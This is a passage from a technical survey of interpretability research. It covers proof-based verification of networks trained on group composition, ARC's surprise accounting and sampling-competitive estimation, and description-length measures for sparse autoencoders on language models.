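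Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same task and architecture and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except for the one-number sign representation. They noticed that most neurons' weights take only a few distinct values. Suppose a neuron tests whether x⋆y moves the object in place 1 to place 5. First y moves that object to some place p. Then x moves the object in some place q to place 5. So x⋆y moves the object from 1 to 5 only if p and q are the same place. The neuron's right weight is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 depending on p, and its left weight depends on q in the same way but with the opposite sign. If p equals q, the weights cancel and the neuron outputs zero. If the output is positive, the answer can't be any of the 24 permutations that move 1 to 5, so the neuron lowers their scores relative to the rest. ReLU also sets negative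 sums to zero, and other neurons with the signs reversed cover those cases.

The 24 permutations that share a value of p form a coset, which is a shifted copy of a subgroup. A subgroup is a smaller group inside the larger one, in this case the permutations that leave place 1 unchanged. Stander and colleagues trained 228 networks on permutations of five or six objects. In over 99% of the neurons, some subgroup's cosets accounted for at least part of the variation in the values entering the ReLU, and usually nearly all of it. Removing the neurons without this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-object networks.

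### Vectors that permutations shuffle

Wu and colleagues found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had missed how the neurons fit together. Their own account starts with what they call a ρ-set, a set of vectors that the matrices of a representation only rearrange. For example, every permutation of the four corners of a regular tetrahedron is a rotation or reflection of the tetrahedron, so its 3-by-3 matrix rearranges the four corner vectors. Similarly, each of the 120 standard matrices rearranges a set of five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space.

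All the neurons in one circuit share a direction, a, and the height of a vector b is aᵀb. Suppose the five heights are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. Each neuron has a pair of vectors from the set, b and b′. Its left weight is the height of b after x⁻¹ moves it, and its right weight is minus the height of b′ after y moves it. With only five heights, each list of weights has only five distinct values, the pattern that Stander and colleagues saw. The weights are also combinations of entries of ρ, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. Wu and colleagues prove that any list of weights with both properties comes from a ρ-set.

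The circuit has a neuron for each of the 25 pairs, and adding up their contributions gives answer z the score

f(z | x, y) = −Σ bᵀρ(z)b′ · ReLU[bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′].

Since x⁻¹ and y only shuffle the vectors, the sum runs through the same 25 pairs whatever x and y are, in a different order. Relabelling the pairs turns it into

f(z | x, y) = −Σ bᵀρ(g)b′ · ReLU[aᵀb − aᵀb′], where g = x⁻¹⋆z⋆y⁻¹.

The inputs now appear only inside g, a permutation that changes nothing exactly when z is the right answer. An answer's score therefore depends only on how it differs from the right one, as it did with cos(k(a+b−c)) in modular addition. Wu and colleagues call this bi-equivariance, because the outputs respect the group's symmetry in both inputs.

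For the five-vector set, the score is a constant minus the total amount by which g raises vectors. For the right answer, g raises none of them. If g swaps the vectors at heights 0 and 2, it raises one of them by 2, so that answer scores 2 lower. Any other rearrangement lowers the score by at least 2, so the right answer scores 2 higher than the next-best answer for every pair of inputs.

The account also helps explain a result that Chughtai and colleagues had left unexplained: their networks learned the standard representation much more often than another one that also uses 4-by-4 matrices. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the other, so a complete circuit takes 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other. The representation that needs the largest set, with 20 vectors and 400 neurons, never appeared in 50 training runs. Neuron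 count doesn't fully explain which representations networks learn, though. One of the 5-by-5 representations needs 144 neurons, more than the 128 in the main network, but Chughtai and colleagues found that some networks learned it anyway.

### Checking an interpretation without trusting it

To score an explanation, Wu and colleagues write a verifier, which does the same job as the program C in the Max-of-K proofs and takes an interpretation along with the weights. For the ρ-set account, the interpretation lists each neuron's representation, vectors and strength. The verifier works in four steps:

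1. It checks that the listed vectors really form ρ-sets and that the neurons in each circuit share the direction a and have matching strengths. It then builds an idealised network with exactly these weights.
2. It finds the idealised network's margin, the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer.
3. For each pair of inputs, it calculates a limit on how much of that lead the real network could lose.
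4. It counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than the limit.

For example, suppose the right answer leads by 10 in the idealised network. If the real network scores the right answer at most 4 lower and every wrong answer at most 3 higher, the right answer still leads by at least 3, and the verifier counts the pair as correct.

The bound has to be valid even if the interpretation is false. Otherwise, an interpretation could consist of the claim that the network is 100% accurate, and a verifier that accepted it would prove nothing. Here, a false interpretation produces an idealised network that composes permutations well but has little in common with the real one, so the limit in step 3 is large and few pairs pass. As with the gap table for Max-of-K, a mistake can only lower the guarantee, so researchers can use any method to look for an interpretation. Wu and colleagues used an automated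 search with a fragile clustering step, so they ran it several times for each network and kept the interpretation with the best bound.

Step 2 takes only one run because bi-equivariance gives the idealised network the same margin for all 14,400 pairs. Most of the computation is in step 3, which still covers every pair. For each pair, the verifier compares the 128 real neuron outputs with the idealised ones and multiplies the overall size of the difference by the size of the largest output weight vector for any answer. This product, together with similar terms for errors in the output weights and biases, bounds the error in all 120 logits at once, without calculating any of them. For m neurons and a group of size n, the computation grows as O(mn²), compared with O(mn³) for brute force. With m = 128 and n = 120, mn² is about 1.8 million and mn³ is about 221 million.

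### Results on 100 networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the permutations of five objects and timed the verifiers as a proxy for counting operations. Brute force took 2.20 seconds on average and gave the exact accuracy, which averaged 100%. The ρ-set verifier took 0.75 seconds, not counting the search for the interpretation, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 50.4% on average. It was only about three times faster than brute force, presumably because overheads offset most of the difference in growth rates at this size.

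Most guarantees were far from the average, with 45 of the 100 networks getting at least 95% and about half getting 0%. Inspection showed that 55 of the networks fit the ρ-set account, and their guarantees averaged 91.7%. These 55 contributed 50.4 percentage points to the average across all 100 networks, and the rest contributed essentially nothing.

Brute force, which requires no understanding of the network, can check about a third of the pairs in 0.75 seconds, which guarantees about 34% accuracy. The ρ-set verifier does far better than this on networks that fit the explanation and worse on those that don't. The 91.7% is an average over networks selected after training, so 50.4% is a fairer measure of how well the explanation covers the task.

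The coset verifier couldn't guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network. It builds its idealised network by averaging each neuron's weights over the cosets. The right answer led in these idealised networks, but the bound on the error was much larger than the lead. Wu and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the coset account. The account doesn't specify which five numbers the network uses, and many sets would cancel when p equals q. If two of the numbers are nearly equal, the neuron barely fires for some pairs that it should rule out, so the verifier has to allow for the worst case. The account also includes little detail about the output weights and omits the output biases, which turned out to be large. Training networks without biases didn't help.

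Wu and colleagues report no separate verifier for the matrix account, which treats the ReLU layer as a black box. Their proofs therefore compare only the coset and ρ-set accounts.

### The networks that did not fit

The 45 exceptions differ from the account in two ways. In some networks, the direction a varies from neuron to neuron, so the vectors have no common set of heights and the relabelling that removes x and y from the formula fails. These networks tend to have higher loss and larger weights, so Wu and colleagues suspect that training converged to a poor solution. In other networks, some pairs of vectors have no neuron. Wu and colleagues speculate that such a network approximates the full sum with the neurons it has, much as the modular addition networks approximate an integral.

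Missing pairs are more common in other groups. The account fails for 48% of networks trained on the 24 permutations of four objects and for 78% of those trained on the 60 even permutations of five objects.

Wu and colleagues discovered the exceptions because the proofs failed. All 100 networks pass the neuron-by-neuron tests behind the matrix and coset accounts, so those tests didn't reveal that nearly half of the networks work differently. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses networks that square their inputs instead of applying ReLU. It proves that training almost always drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation, with its three lists of weights aligned much as Wu and colleagues observed. For groups in which order matters, this result covers neurons only individually, so it doesn't guarantee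 the two conditions that failed in the exceptions, which are that neurons share a direction and that they cover every pair.

### Tight bounds and vacuous bounds

A tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation when the proof is much shorter than brute force. The verifier can't return a high bound by mistake, and it can reach one with little computation only if the real network stays close to the idealised one on nearly every input. For the 45 networks with guarantees of at least 95%, it is hard to see how the ρ-set account could be badly wrong.

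A vacuous bound is much harder to interpret. The explanation may be false, or it may be true but incomplete, or someone may have translated it badly into a proof. Wu and colleagues concede that some of their coset verifier's worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary. They also wrote the verifier while proposing a rival account, and someone more committed to cosets might write a better one. A score of 0%, the same as for no explanation, is certainly too harsh, because the coset explanation is partly correct. The ρ-set account itself implies that neurons' input weights are constant on cosets.

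The ρ-set account has the same problem when the quantity being bounded changes. Wu and colleagues tried to use the same interpretations to bound loss instead of accuracy, and got no meaningful results even for networks with excellent accuracy guarantees. The explanation was no worse than before, but they had adapted methods designed for accuracy, and a good bound on loss would probably need new ones.

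*Interactions between crosscoder features* cites this line of work as showing that more detailed explanations give better bounds. The comparison supports that claim, but it doesn't establish how much better the ρ-set account is, because the difference between 0% and 50.4% reflects both the explanations and the skill that went into each proof.

### Causal interventions

Stander and colleagues tested the coset account by changing their networks and checking whether performance changed as they expected. Wu and colleagues repeated the tests on 128 networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group of integers modulo 53 has no subgroups except itself and the one containing only zero, so no useful cosets exist. The table gives average accuracy.

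| Change to the network | Permutations of five objects | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the left and right inputs' weights | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of the left weights only | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise averaging +1 | 88% | 49.8% |
| Add noise averaging −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

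Every change has the same kind of effect in both columns, although noise does more damage to the modular addition networks, which had less training. These tests are weak evidence for the coset explanation because they come out the same way whether or not a network uses cosets.

Replacing ReLU with the absolute value cut the loss on permutations from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, and the ρ-set formula explains this drop without cosets. Stander and colleagues had considered it a strange property that the matrix account did not predict, and the test had seemed the most informative one. Yip and colleagues split ReLU into x/2 and |x|/2 for modular addition, and the same split works here. The x/2 part again adds up to zero, so using |x| doubles the useful signal. A network that is already right on almost all inputs then assigns higher probability to the correct answers, which lowers its loss.

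Wu and colleagues conclude that interventions and proofs have opposite strengths. If an intervention's result contradicts an explanation's prediction, that is strong evidence that the explanation is wrong, but a result that matches the prediction is weaker evidence that it is right. Choosing between explanations is also difficult outside group composition. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) lists every candidate explanation for very small networks that compute logical functions, and finds that existing criteria fail to single out one explanation at any stage.

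The choice of modulo 53 as a case without cosets needs a qualification, because McCracken and colleagues argue that modular addition networks use "approximate cosets" even when the modulus is prime. These are sets of numbers that land close together when the numbers are placed around a circle in steps of a fixed size, and a neuron responds to the members of each set with similar but unequal strength. *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*, by McCracken, Wei and colleagues, reports both exact and approximate cosets in networks that compose the rotations and reflections of regular polygons. The interventions may therefore have detected something that the two kinds of network share. The shared feature can't have been the weights Stander and colleagues described, which are constant on exact cosets, since a cosine wave at any of the frequencies available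 modulo 53 has no such cosets to be constant on. A proof based on approximate cosets would have to specify how much the weights vary within each one, or its verifier would face the same worst cases that made the coset verifier fail.

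## Boolean circuits: scoring explanations that are not proofs

An estimate such as Wu's for the Max-of-K network comes with no guarantee, so it has no proof length to count. It still has to be scored, because a lucky guess can be close to a network's true accuracy without explaining anything. ARC has proposed two ways to do this. Surprise accounting (2024) counts bits, and the matching sampling principle (2025) compares an estimate with what random sampling could achieve in the same computing time.

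### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC introduced surprise accounting with a small Boolean circuit, which combines TRUE and FALSE values through gates. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses a single value. In ARC's circuit, eight inputs enter a tree of seven AND and OR gates, which reduces them to four values, then two, then one. The same inputs also enter a second tree of the same shape, and a final gate combines the two results. NOT gates sit on some of the connections, apparently at random. Yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 2^8 = 256 combinations of inputs.

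The score for an explanation of this fact is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise left given the explanation.

The second term works like L(D|H) in the minimum description length principle. If the explanation assigns probability p to TRUE on each input, the 256 outputs take 256 × log2(1/p) bits to encode. The first term counts the times something in the circuit fitted the explanation when it could just as easily not have.

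| What someone has noticed | Bits for the explanation | Probability of TRUE | Bits left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50% | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 75% | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 78.125% | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 100% | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely, so each output takes one bit to encode. The total is 256 bits, one for each case that a brute-force proof would check. The second explanation, that the final gate is OR, takes one bit to state because the gate could have been AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so each output then takes only 0.415 bits.

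The third explanation compares the two trees connection by connection. There are 15 pairs of corresponding connections: eight where the inputs enter, four at the next level, two at the level after that, and one at the final gate. Exactly one connection has a NOT gate in each of the eight outer pairs, while either both or neither have one in each of the seven inner pairs. Each pair can either match or differ, so this pattern takes 15 bits to specify.

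It also makes the trees tend to disagree. The two values in each input pair are always opposite, so their correlation is −1. Each layer of gates then halves the correlation, and ARC leaves the precise reason as an exercise. One way to see this is to write TRUE as +1 and FALSE as −1. An AND gate with inputs x and y outputs (x + y + xy − 1)/2, and an OR gate outputs (x + y − xy + 1)/2. Someone who hasn't noticed how the gates are arranged has to treat each one as an independent coin toss between AND and OR, with an average output of (x + y)/2. If the corresponding gate in the other tree has inputs x′ and y′, the average product of the two outputs is the average of (x + y)(x′ + y′)/4. When x and x′ have a correlation of −c, as do y and y′, and the other pairs are uncorrelated, this equals −c/2.

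Three layers of gates reduce the correlation to −0.125. The final OR gate outputs FALSE only when both trees do, and the correlation lowers the chance of that from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.875 = 0.21875. The gate therefore outputs TRUE with probability 78.125%. This saves 15.08 bits on the 256 outputs, almost exactly the number needed to describe the pattern.

The last explanation also includes the fact that wherever one tree has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. This takes seven bits, one for each pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws, swapping AND with OR and negating the inputs negates the output, so the second tree always outputs the opposite of the first. One of them must be TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE.

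Neither pattern helps much without the other. By the same arithmetic, noticing only the AND and OR pattern would add seven bits and save none, for a total of 114.25. Together the patterns add 22 bits and save 106.25. This could be a problem for ARC's plan to find explanations automatically by minimising total surprise. A search that kept an observation only when it lowered the total would be unlikely to go beyond the OR gate. For example, tracing the NOT gates from one input to the final gate adds four bits and saves only 1.9.

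Of the three explanations, only the last is a proof. The other two make TRUE more likely without ruling out FALSE on any input.

### Who decides what counts as one bit

The two terms play the same roles as proof length and bound tightness. Surprise accounting measures both in bits, so it gives a fixed way to weigh one against the other, which the Max-of-K proofs lacked.

ARC compares the total to the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which statisticians use to choose between models. Up to a constant factor, and written in bits, it is

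(k/2) × log2(n) + log2(1/L),

where k is the number of parameters fitted to the data, n the number of data points and L the probability that the fitted model gives the data. With 256 data points, each parameter costs four bits. ARC charges one because each of its parameters has only two possible values. At four bits each, the NOT pattern would cost 60 bits to save 15, though the full explanation would still have the lowest total, at 92.

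ARC's count of one bit depends on what it treats as the default, and no default is neutral, just as no language for L(H) is neutral. ARC adds no bits for the shape of the trees or for the fact that both receive the inputs in matching order. Someone who thought every order of the eight inputs was equally likely would add log2(40,320), or about 15.3 bits, for noticing the match. Someone who expected circuits to contain reversed copies of themselves would count far fewer than 22 bits for the two patterns.

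A partial check is to compare the total with the amount of optimization used to produce the circuit. ARC's researcher built the circuit by choosing one tree at random, making a reversed copy and joining the two with an OR gate. A random circuit of this shape would meet all 23 conditions about once in 2^23 tries, so the construction applied 23 bits of optimization. The explanation's total is also 23 bits, so there is no reason to look for a better explanation. Changing the default would usually change both numbers together, which makes the comparison more robust than either number. But the comparison requires knowing how much optimization took place, and for a trained network the only figure that is easy to get is an upper limit, the number of bits in the weights.

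In *AlgZoo*, ARC tried this on a trained network with 10 weights. The network reads two numbers in sequence and outputs the position of the smaller one. It is wrong on about one random input in 13,000. The difference between its two logits is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs and the coefficients depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four regions, the network answers correctly as long as the correct coefficient is the larger. In the other two, the coefficients have to be almost equal, and they agree to about one part in 2^11.

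ARC counts 14 bits for the signs of the weights and the sizes of four of them, four bits for the larger coefficients, and 22 bits for the two near-equalities. The error rate follows almost exactly from these facts, so the total is about 40 bits. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimization that training applied, and it defines a full understanding as one whose total is no higher than that amount. The match involves some judgement. For example, swapping the network's two neurons changes the signs of some weights without changing any output, so one could argue for 39 bits.

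In larger networks, it is less clear what the first term should measure. It could be the number of bits needed to write the explanation down, the change the explanation makes to the probabilities of the network's internal values, or the computing time the explanation adds. The first two agree for the Boolean circuit but may differ elsewhere.

### Competing with random sampling

ARC now puts more weight on its second score. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, Hilton (2025) said it had always been confusing to work out why a formal requirement stated in bits of surprise was necessary. The newer score tests whether an explanation lets someone estimate a network's average output at least as well as they could by running the network on random inputs.

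Sampling is a hard way of estimating a network's average output to beat, because the expected squared error over N random runs is the variance of a single output divided by N, however complicated the network is. If a network is right half the time, 10,000 runs estimate its accuracy with a standard error of half a percentage point.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* presents the first version of the matching sampling principle as a conjecture that every architecture has an estimator, G, and every network of that architecture has an explanation, π, such that G and π together stay within three limits. The limits depend on ε, the error allowed in the estimate.

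| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Size of the explanation | Proportional to the size of the network's weights |
| Running time of the estimator | Proportional to 1/ε² runs of the network |
| Squared error of the estimate | ε² times the variance of the network's output |

The last two limits describe sampling with 1/ε² inputs, so a tolerance of 0.01 means 10,000 runs. Fourth, the estimator must be "mechanistic", meaning that it derives its estimate from the network's structure.

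Knowing a network's structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare output. Suppose a program classifies a network's output as catastrophic when three conditions all hold, and each condition holds on one input in a million. If the structure of the network and the program implies that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^-6 × 10^-6 × 10^-6 = 10^-18. Observing one by random sampling would take about 10^18 samples, but estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million.

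The estimate relies on the three conditions being independent. If one rare cause triggered all of them, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. The example also estimates each condition's probability by sampling, so it shows the value of structure but is not fully mechanistic.

The principle is limited to matching sampling because some facts about a network have no explanation. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits, only the first 10 affect its output, and by chance it outputs TRUE on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Sampling takes about 10,000 runs to tell this from 50%. If an explanation identifies the 90 bits that don't matter, the estimator can get the exact figure by running all 1,024 cases. But if it has time for only 512 runs, it does only slightly better than sampling. ARC expects larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure to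 use.

### An explanation that contains the answer

The first version has a loophole. A network's average output is a single number, so π can be that number and G can print it. This would stay within all three limits without explaining anything about the network.

ARC's repair is to make G estimate many averages. The network now takes two inputs, a context c and a random input x, and G has to estimate the network's average output over x for a randomly chosen c, using an explanation that can't depend on c. If c is 100 bits long, there are 2^100 averages, far too many to list in an explanation the size of the network. But if c is only 10 bits long, a large network's explanation has room for all 1,024, so the repair works only when there are more averages than the explanation can hold.

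ARC limits the average error over all c, not the error for each c. The network might run c as a program, and limiting the error for each c would then require G to predict what every possible program does, with no explanation of how the program works.

The estimator G also does not check whether the explanation π is true. A false π can push an estimate in either direction, whereas a false interpretation in a compact proof could only lower the guarantee. ARC accepts this because it wants the method that produces explanations to come with its own evidence of accuracy, averaged over the randomness of training. Checking π would also require allowing G more time, by a factor equal to the size of the weights.

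### What "mechanistic" means

Without the fourth condition, the principle would be trivially true, because random sampling stays within the other limits on average and needs no explanation. The substance of the conjecture therefore depends on the word "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by one of its researchers, gives the working rule that an estimator should never assume that unseen behaviour is like observed behaviour. Suppose a rough analysis of a network with n-bit inputs suggests an average output of 0, and the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator would estimate it as 100/2^n, because it doesn't assume that the other inputs are like those 100. It may answer 1 only if π justifies that assumption. The rule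 allows the estimator to choose at random which inputs to examine, as long as it doesn't generalise from them.

Hilton said that ARC's researchers can confidently classify most methods as mechanistic or not, but can't yet state a definition that anyone else could check. This is a weakness in a measure of understanding, because an outsider who thinks an estimator uses some sampling can only ask ARC whether it still counts as mechanistic, whereas anyone can count the steps in a proof to check its length.

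### Networks with random weights

ARC has had the most success with untrained networks. Their weights are random, so they have no learned structure to point out, and π can be empty.

By late 2025, ARC had a mechanistic method that was competitive with sampling on a simpler problem: estimating the chance that a random point lies on the chosen side of each of many random planes. This is also the chance that a one-layer ReLU network outputs all zeros. The method adds one plane at a time and keeps a polynomial approximation of the region so far. Versions of it estimate the permanent (a relative of the determinant) of a random matrix of +1s and −1s, and how often a random logical formula is true.

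*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) then handled deeper networks. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a stack of weight matrices with a function such as ReLU between them and no attention. The paper estimates the average of each output over normally distributed inputs.

The estimator tracks the distribution of values at each layer without running the network on any input. It describes each distribution using cumulants, a family of summary statistics. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure departures from a normal distribution. The estimator starts from the known cumulants of the inputs, combines them according to the weights at each matrix, and uses a polynomial approximation at each ReLU. It keeps cumulants up to some order K and returns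 the averages at the end.

The leftover noise in the Max-of-K network seemed to require this kind of typical-case reasoning, which a theorem now supports for random weights. With a fixed number of layers, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the number of neurons per layer. To reach a small enough error ε, the best version needs time proportional to n/ε², while sampling needs n²/ε². The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments use ReLU.

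At a width of 256 neurons, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and between 10 and 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling when K reached 4. When Wu and colleagues removed two adjustments that mostly deal with cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once, the error no longer shrank as width increased.

The largest gains came on rare events. The researchers asked how often a value inside the network exceeds a high threshold, and gave the estimator about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs. With that much computation, sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than about one in 5,695. The estimator had a relative error under 30% for events up to 100 times rarer than that, and it beat every alternative the researchers tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

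These figures count operations, but the estimator often takes longer to run than sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes this to a lack of effort on making it fast. Nobody yet knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling in very deep random networks, or in narrow ones when the required error is tiny. The center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* announced a contest for better methods, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

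Because π is empty here, the result tests only the estimator, not the explanations. It shows that reasoning from the weights can beat sampling when there is no structure to discover. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, with the changes from each training step still to handle.

### Networks with trained weights

Training can make a few high-order cumulants important, and an estimator that keeps only the low-order ones will miss them. Wu and colleagues saw a possible sign of this when they used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. The training worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the accuracy guarantees no longer apply once the weights have changed. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress, but no full solution, for networks with two layers of weights and a very wide hidden layer, where only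 the second layer is trained.

ARC's earlier experiments on trained language models were less encouraging. Hilton described tests on transformers with one to four layers that compared methods for estimating the probability that a particular token would get the highest logit. The probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. ARC's best method based on the network's internal values split the values from each run into two parts and recombined parts from different runs, as if they were independent. It did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which runs the network on inputs more likely to produce the token and then corrects for the bias.

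The *AlgZoo* networks show that the difficulty arises even in small models. They have between 8 and 1,408 weights and are trained on simple tasks. ARC has studied three that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

| Numbers in the list | Neurons | Weights | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | Wrong about once in 13,000 | Full |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less full |
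| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | Partial |

For the smallest network, a few operations give an estimate that would take tens of thousands of samples to match. But the method is close to brute force, since it checks the regions one by one, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the list. For the 32-weight network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, and roughly matched sampling.

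Neither approach was enough for the network with 432 weights. ARC found that some neurons track the largest number so far, and that others track the largest number with one position left out. A network that computes all ten of these "leave-one-out" maximums can identify the second-largest number, and ARC built such a network by hand, with 22 neurons and 99% accuracy. The trained network has only 16 neurons. ARC worked out what five of them do, but most of the other 11 have denser connections, and the approximation errors grow as the neurons get more complicated.

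This is a good start on an explanation by the standards of most interpretability research, but it scores nothing yet by ARC's standard, because nobody has turned it into an estimate of the network's accuracy that competes with sampling. ARC says such an estimate would be a major research breakthrough.

### Finding the explanations

Even if the principle is true, it implies only that a good explanation exists. ARC therefore has another version, called "train and explain", in which a second algorithm builds π while the network trains. This algorithm receives the same random choices as the training process and may take at most a constant multiple of the training time. Access to the training process may be necessary, because cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network were scrambled in this way,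 no one could explain it from its finished weights alone.

ARC's best guess is that π should be a compressed version of the weights. If some structure would mislead an estimator designed for random networks, that structure should also make the weights shorter to describe. The estimator could then work from the short description, which would have no structure left to mislead it. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC concedes that this doesn't quite work as stated. A network might start by scrambling its own weights with a function that is hard to reverse, and then the scrambled values would need compressing instead.

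Another difficulty is that a short description can take a long time to run. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, can be described very briefly by the rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed. But recovering the weights from this description means repeating the whole training run. ARC's overview suggests that π might instead be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before, which would take account of both length and running time. The overview says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and calls continued failure "a huge red flag".

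A former ARC researcher has argued that the whole programme has almost no chance of success. One objection is that some facts have no explanation inside the network. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and no analysis of the weights will find a deeper reason. But if explanations may include unexplained facts, one of those facts might be that the model behaves well whenever it is asked to, which is what safety researchers need explained. An explanation could also include too much. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. A search for the best explanation could then rediscover gravity, even though it played no part in the model's behaviour.

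ARC answered these objections in 2026. It no longer accepts unexplained facts about pure computation, such as how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning. Only facts about outside data may go unexplained, and the search should favour simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model. Nobody has to choose which behaviours to explain either, because a single π, about as large as the network, should help with typical questions of every kind. The estimator handles details that have no structure behind them, and it gets more accurate with more time.

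These replies make the programme easier to test, but they don't make explanations easier to find. The *AlgZoo* tasks involve no outside data, so every fact about those networks should either have an explanation or be a matter of computing time. ARC still can't match sampling on the network with 432 weights. Its executive director puts the chance of achieving the programme's most ambitious goals at about 10%.

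## Language models: description length as a training objective

The compact proofs described so far cover networks with one layer, whereas language models usually have many layers and millions or billions of weights. Researchers who study language models usually write a formula for the length of an explanation, or for something close to it, and minimize it through training, without trying to prove anything.

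### Bits in a sparse autoencoder

A language model represents each token internally as a vector of activations, which has 768 entries in the smallest version of GPT-2. Individual entries rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that approximates this vector as a sum of a few features. Its encoder picks the features from a large dictionary and gives each one a strength, and its decoder multiplies each feature's vector by its strength and adds up the results. Researchers usually train SAEs to reconstruct the activations accurately with as few active features as possible.

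Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treated an SAE as a code for sending activations to someone else. The sender transmits the decoder once, and then a list of active features and their strengths for each token. On a large dataset the cost of the decoder hardly matters, and each token takes at most about

L0 × (B + log2 D)

bits, where L0 is the number of active features, D the number of features in the dictionary and B the number of bits for a strength.

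Suppose that the dictionary has 1,024 features, so that naming one takes ten bits, and that six bits are enough for a strength. A token with 20 active features then takes 20 × 16 = 320 bits. (A cleverer code could save some of this. The order of the list carries no information, and naming 20 features out of 1,024 without regard to order takes about 139 bits instead of 200.)

| Features in the dictionary | Active features | Bits per active feature | Total bits |
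|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 20 | 10 + 6 | 320 |
| 2,048 | 19 | 11 + 6 | 323 |
| 2,048 | 18 | 11 + 6 | 306 |
| 16,777,216 | 11 | 24 + 6 | 330 |

Each row is sparser than the one above it, but the last row has the longest description. A larger dictionary usually allows fewer active features, but each doubling of its size adds one bit to the code that identifies each active feature.

Ayonrinde and colleagues applied the formula to an SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 features, of which 65 are active on a typical token. With seven bits for each strength, this comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary could instead have an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so that one feature would always be enough. Naming that feature and giving its strength takes about 2,006 bits. (The published figure is 13,993 because the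 paper multiplies the two parts of the formula instead of adding them.) With either figure, the SAE has the shortest description of the three, though it captures only 93% of the variation in the activations and the other two lose nothing. The one-feature code would also need a decoder with 50,257^128 entries, which its bit count leaves out.

An experiment on images of handwritten digits compared SAEs of many sizes that had the same reconstruction error. The features of the sparsest SAEs looked like whole digits copied from the dataset, and those of the densest looked like small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description had features in between, which resembled pen strokes and could appear in several digits. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a simple dataset. Description length was also used only to choose among SAEs after training, and adding it to the training objective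 was suggested for later work.

### When splitting a feature saves bits

Large SAEs often replace one general feature with many narrow ones, such as dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts. Sparsity can reward this even when it explains nothing new. Suppose A and B are each present on 10% of tokens. An SAE can have one feature for A and one for B, or three features, for A alone, B alone and both together. The SAE with three features is always at least as sparse, because a token with both A and B activates one feature instead of two.

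The table works out two cases, counting only the bits that say which features are present.

| | Two features | Three features |
|---|---|---|
| A and B unrelated: average number active | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| A and B unrelated: bits per token | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| Both present on 9% of tokens: average number active | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Both present on 9% of tokens: bits per token | 0.938 | 0.598 |

An extra feature for A and B together lengthens the description when they are unrelated, but shortens it by more than a third when they nearly always appear together. In the second case, the combination plausibly deserves its own feature. Description length can also favour a less sparse dictionary. If "bird" can be active only when "animal" is, the sender can skip "bird" on every token without an animal. This takes fewer bits than separate features for birds and other animals, even though a bird now activates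 two features.

### From activations to weights

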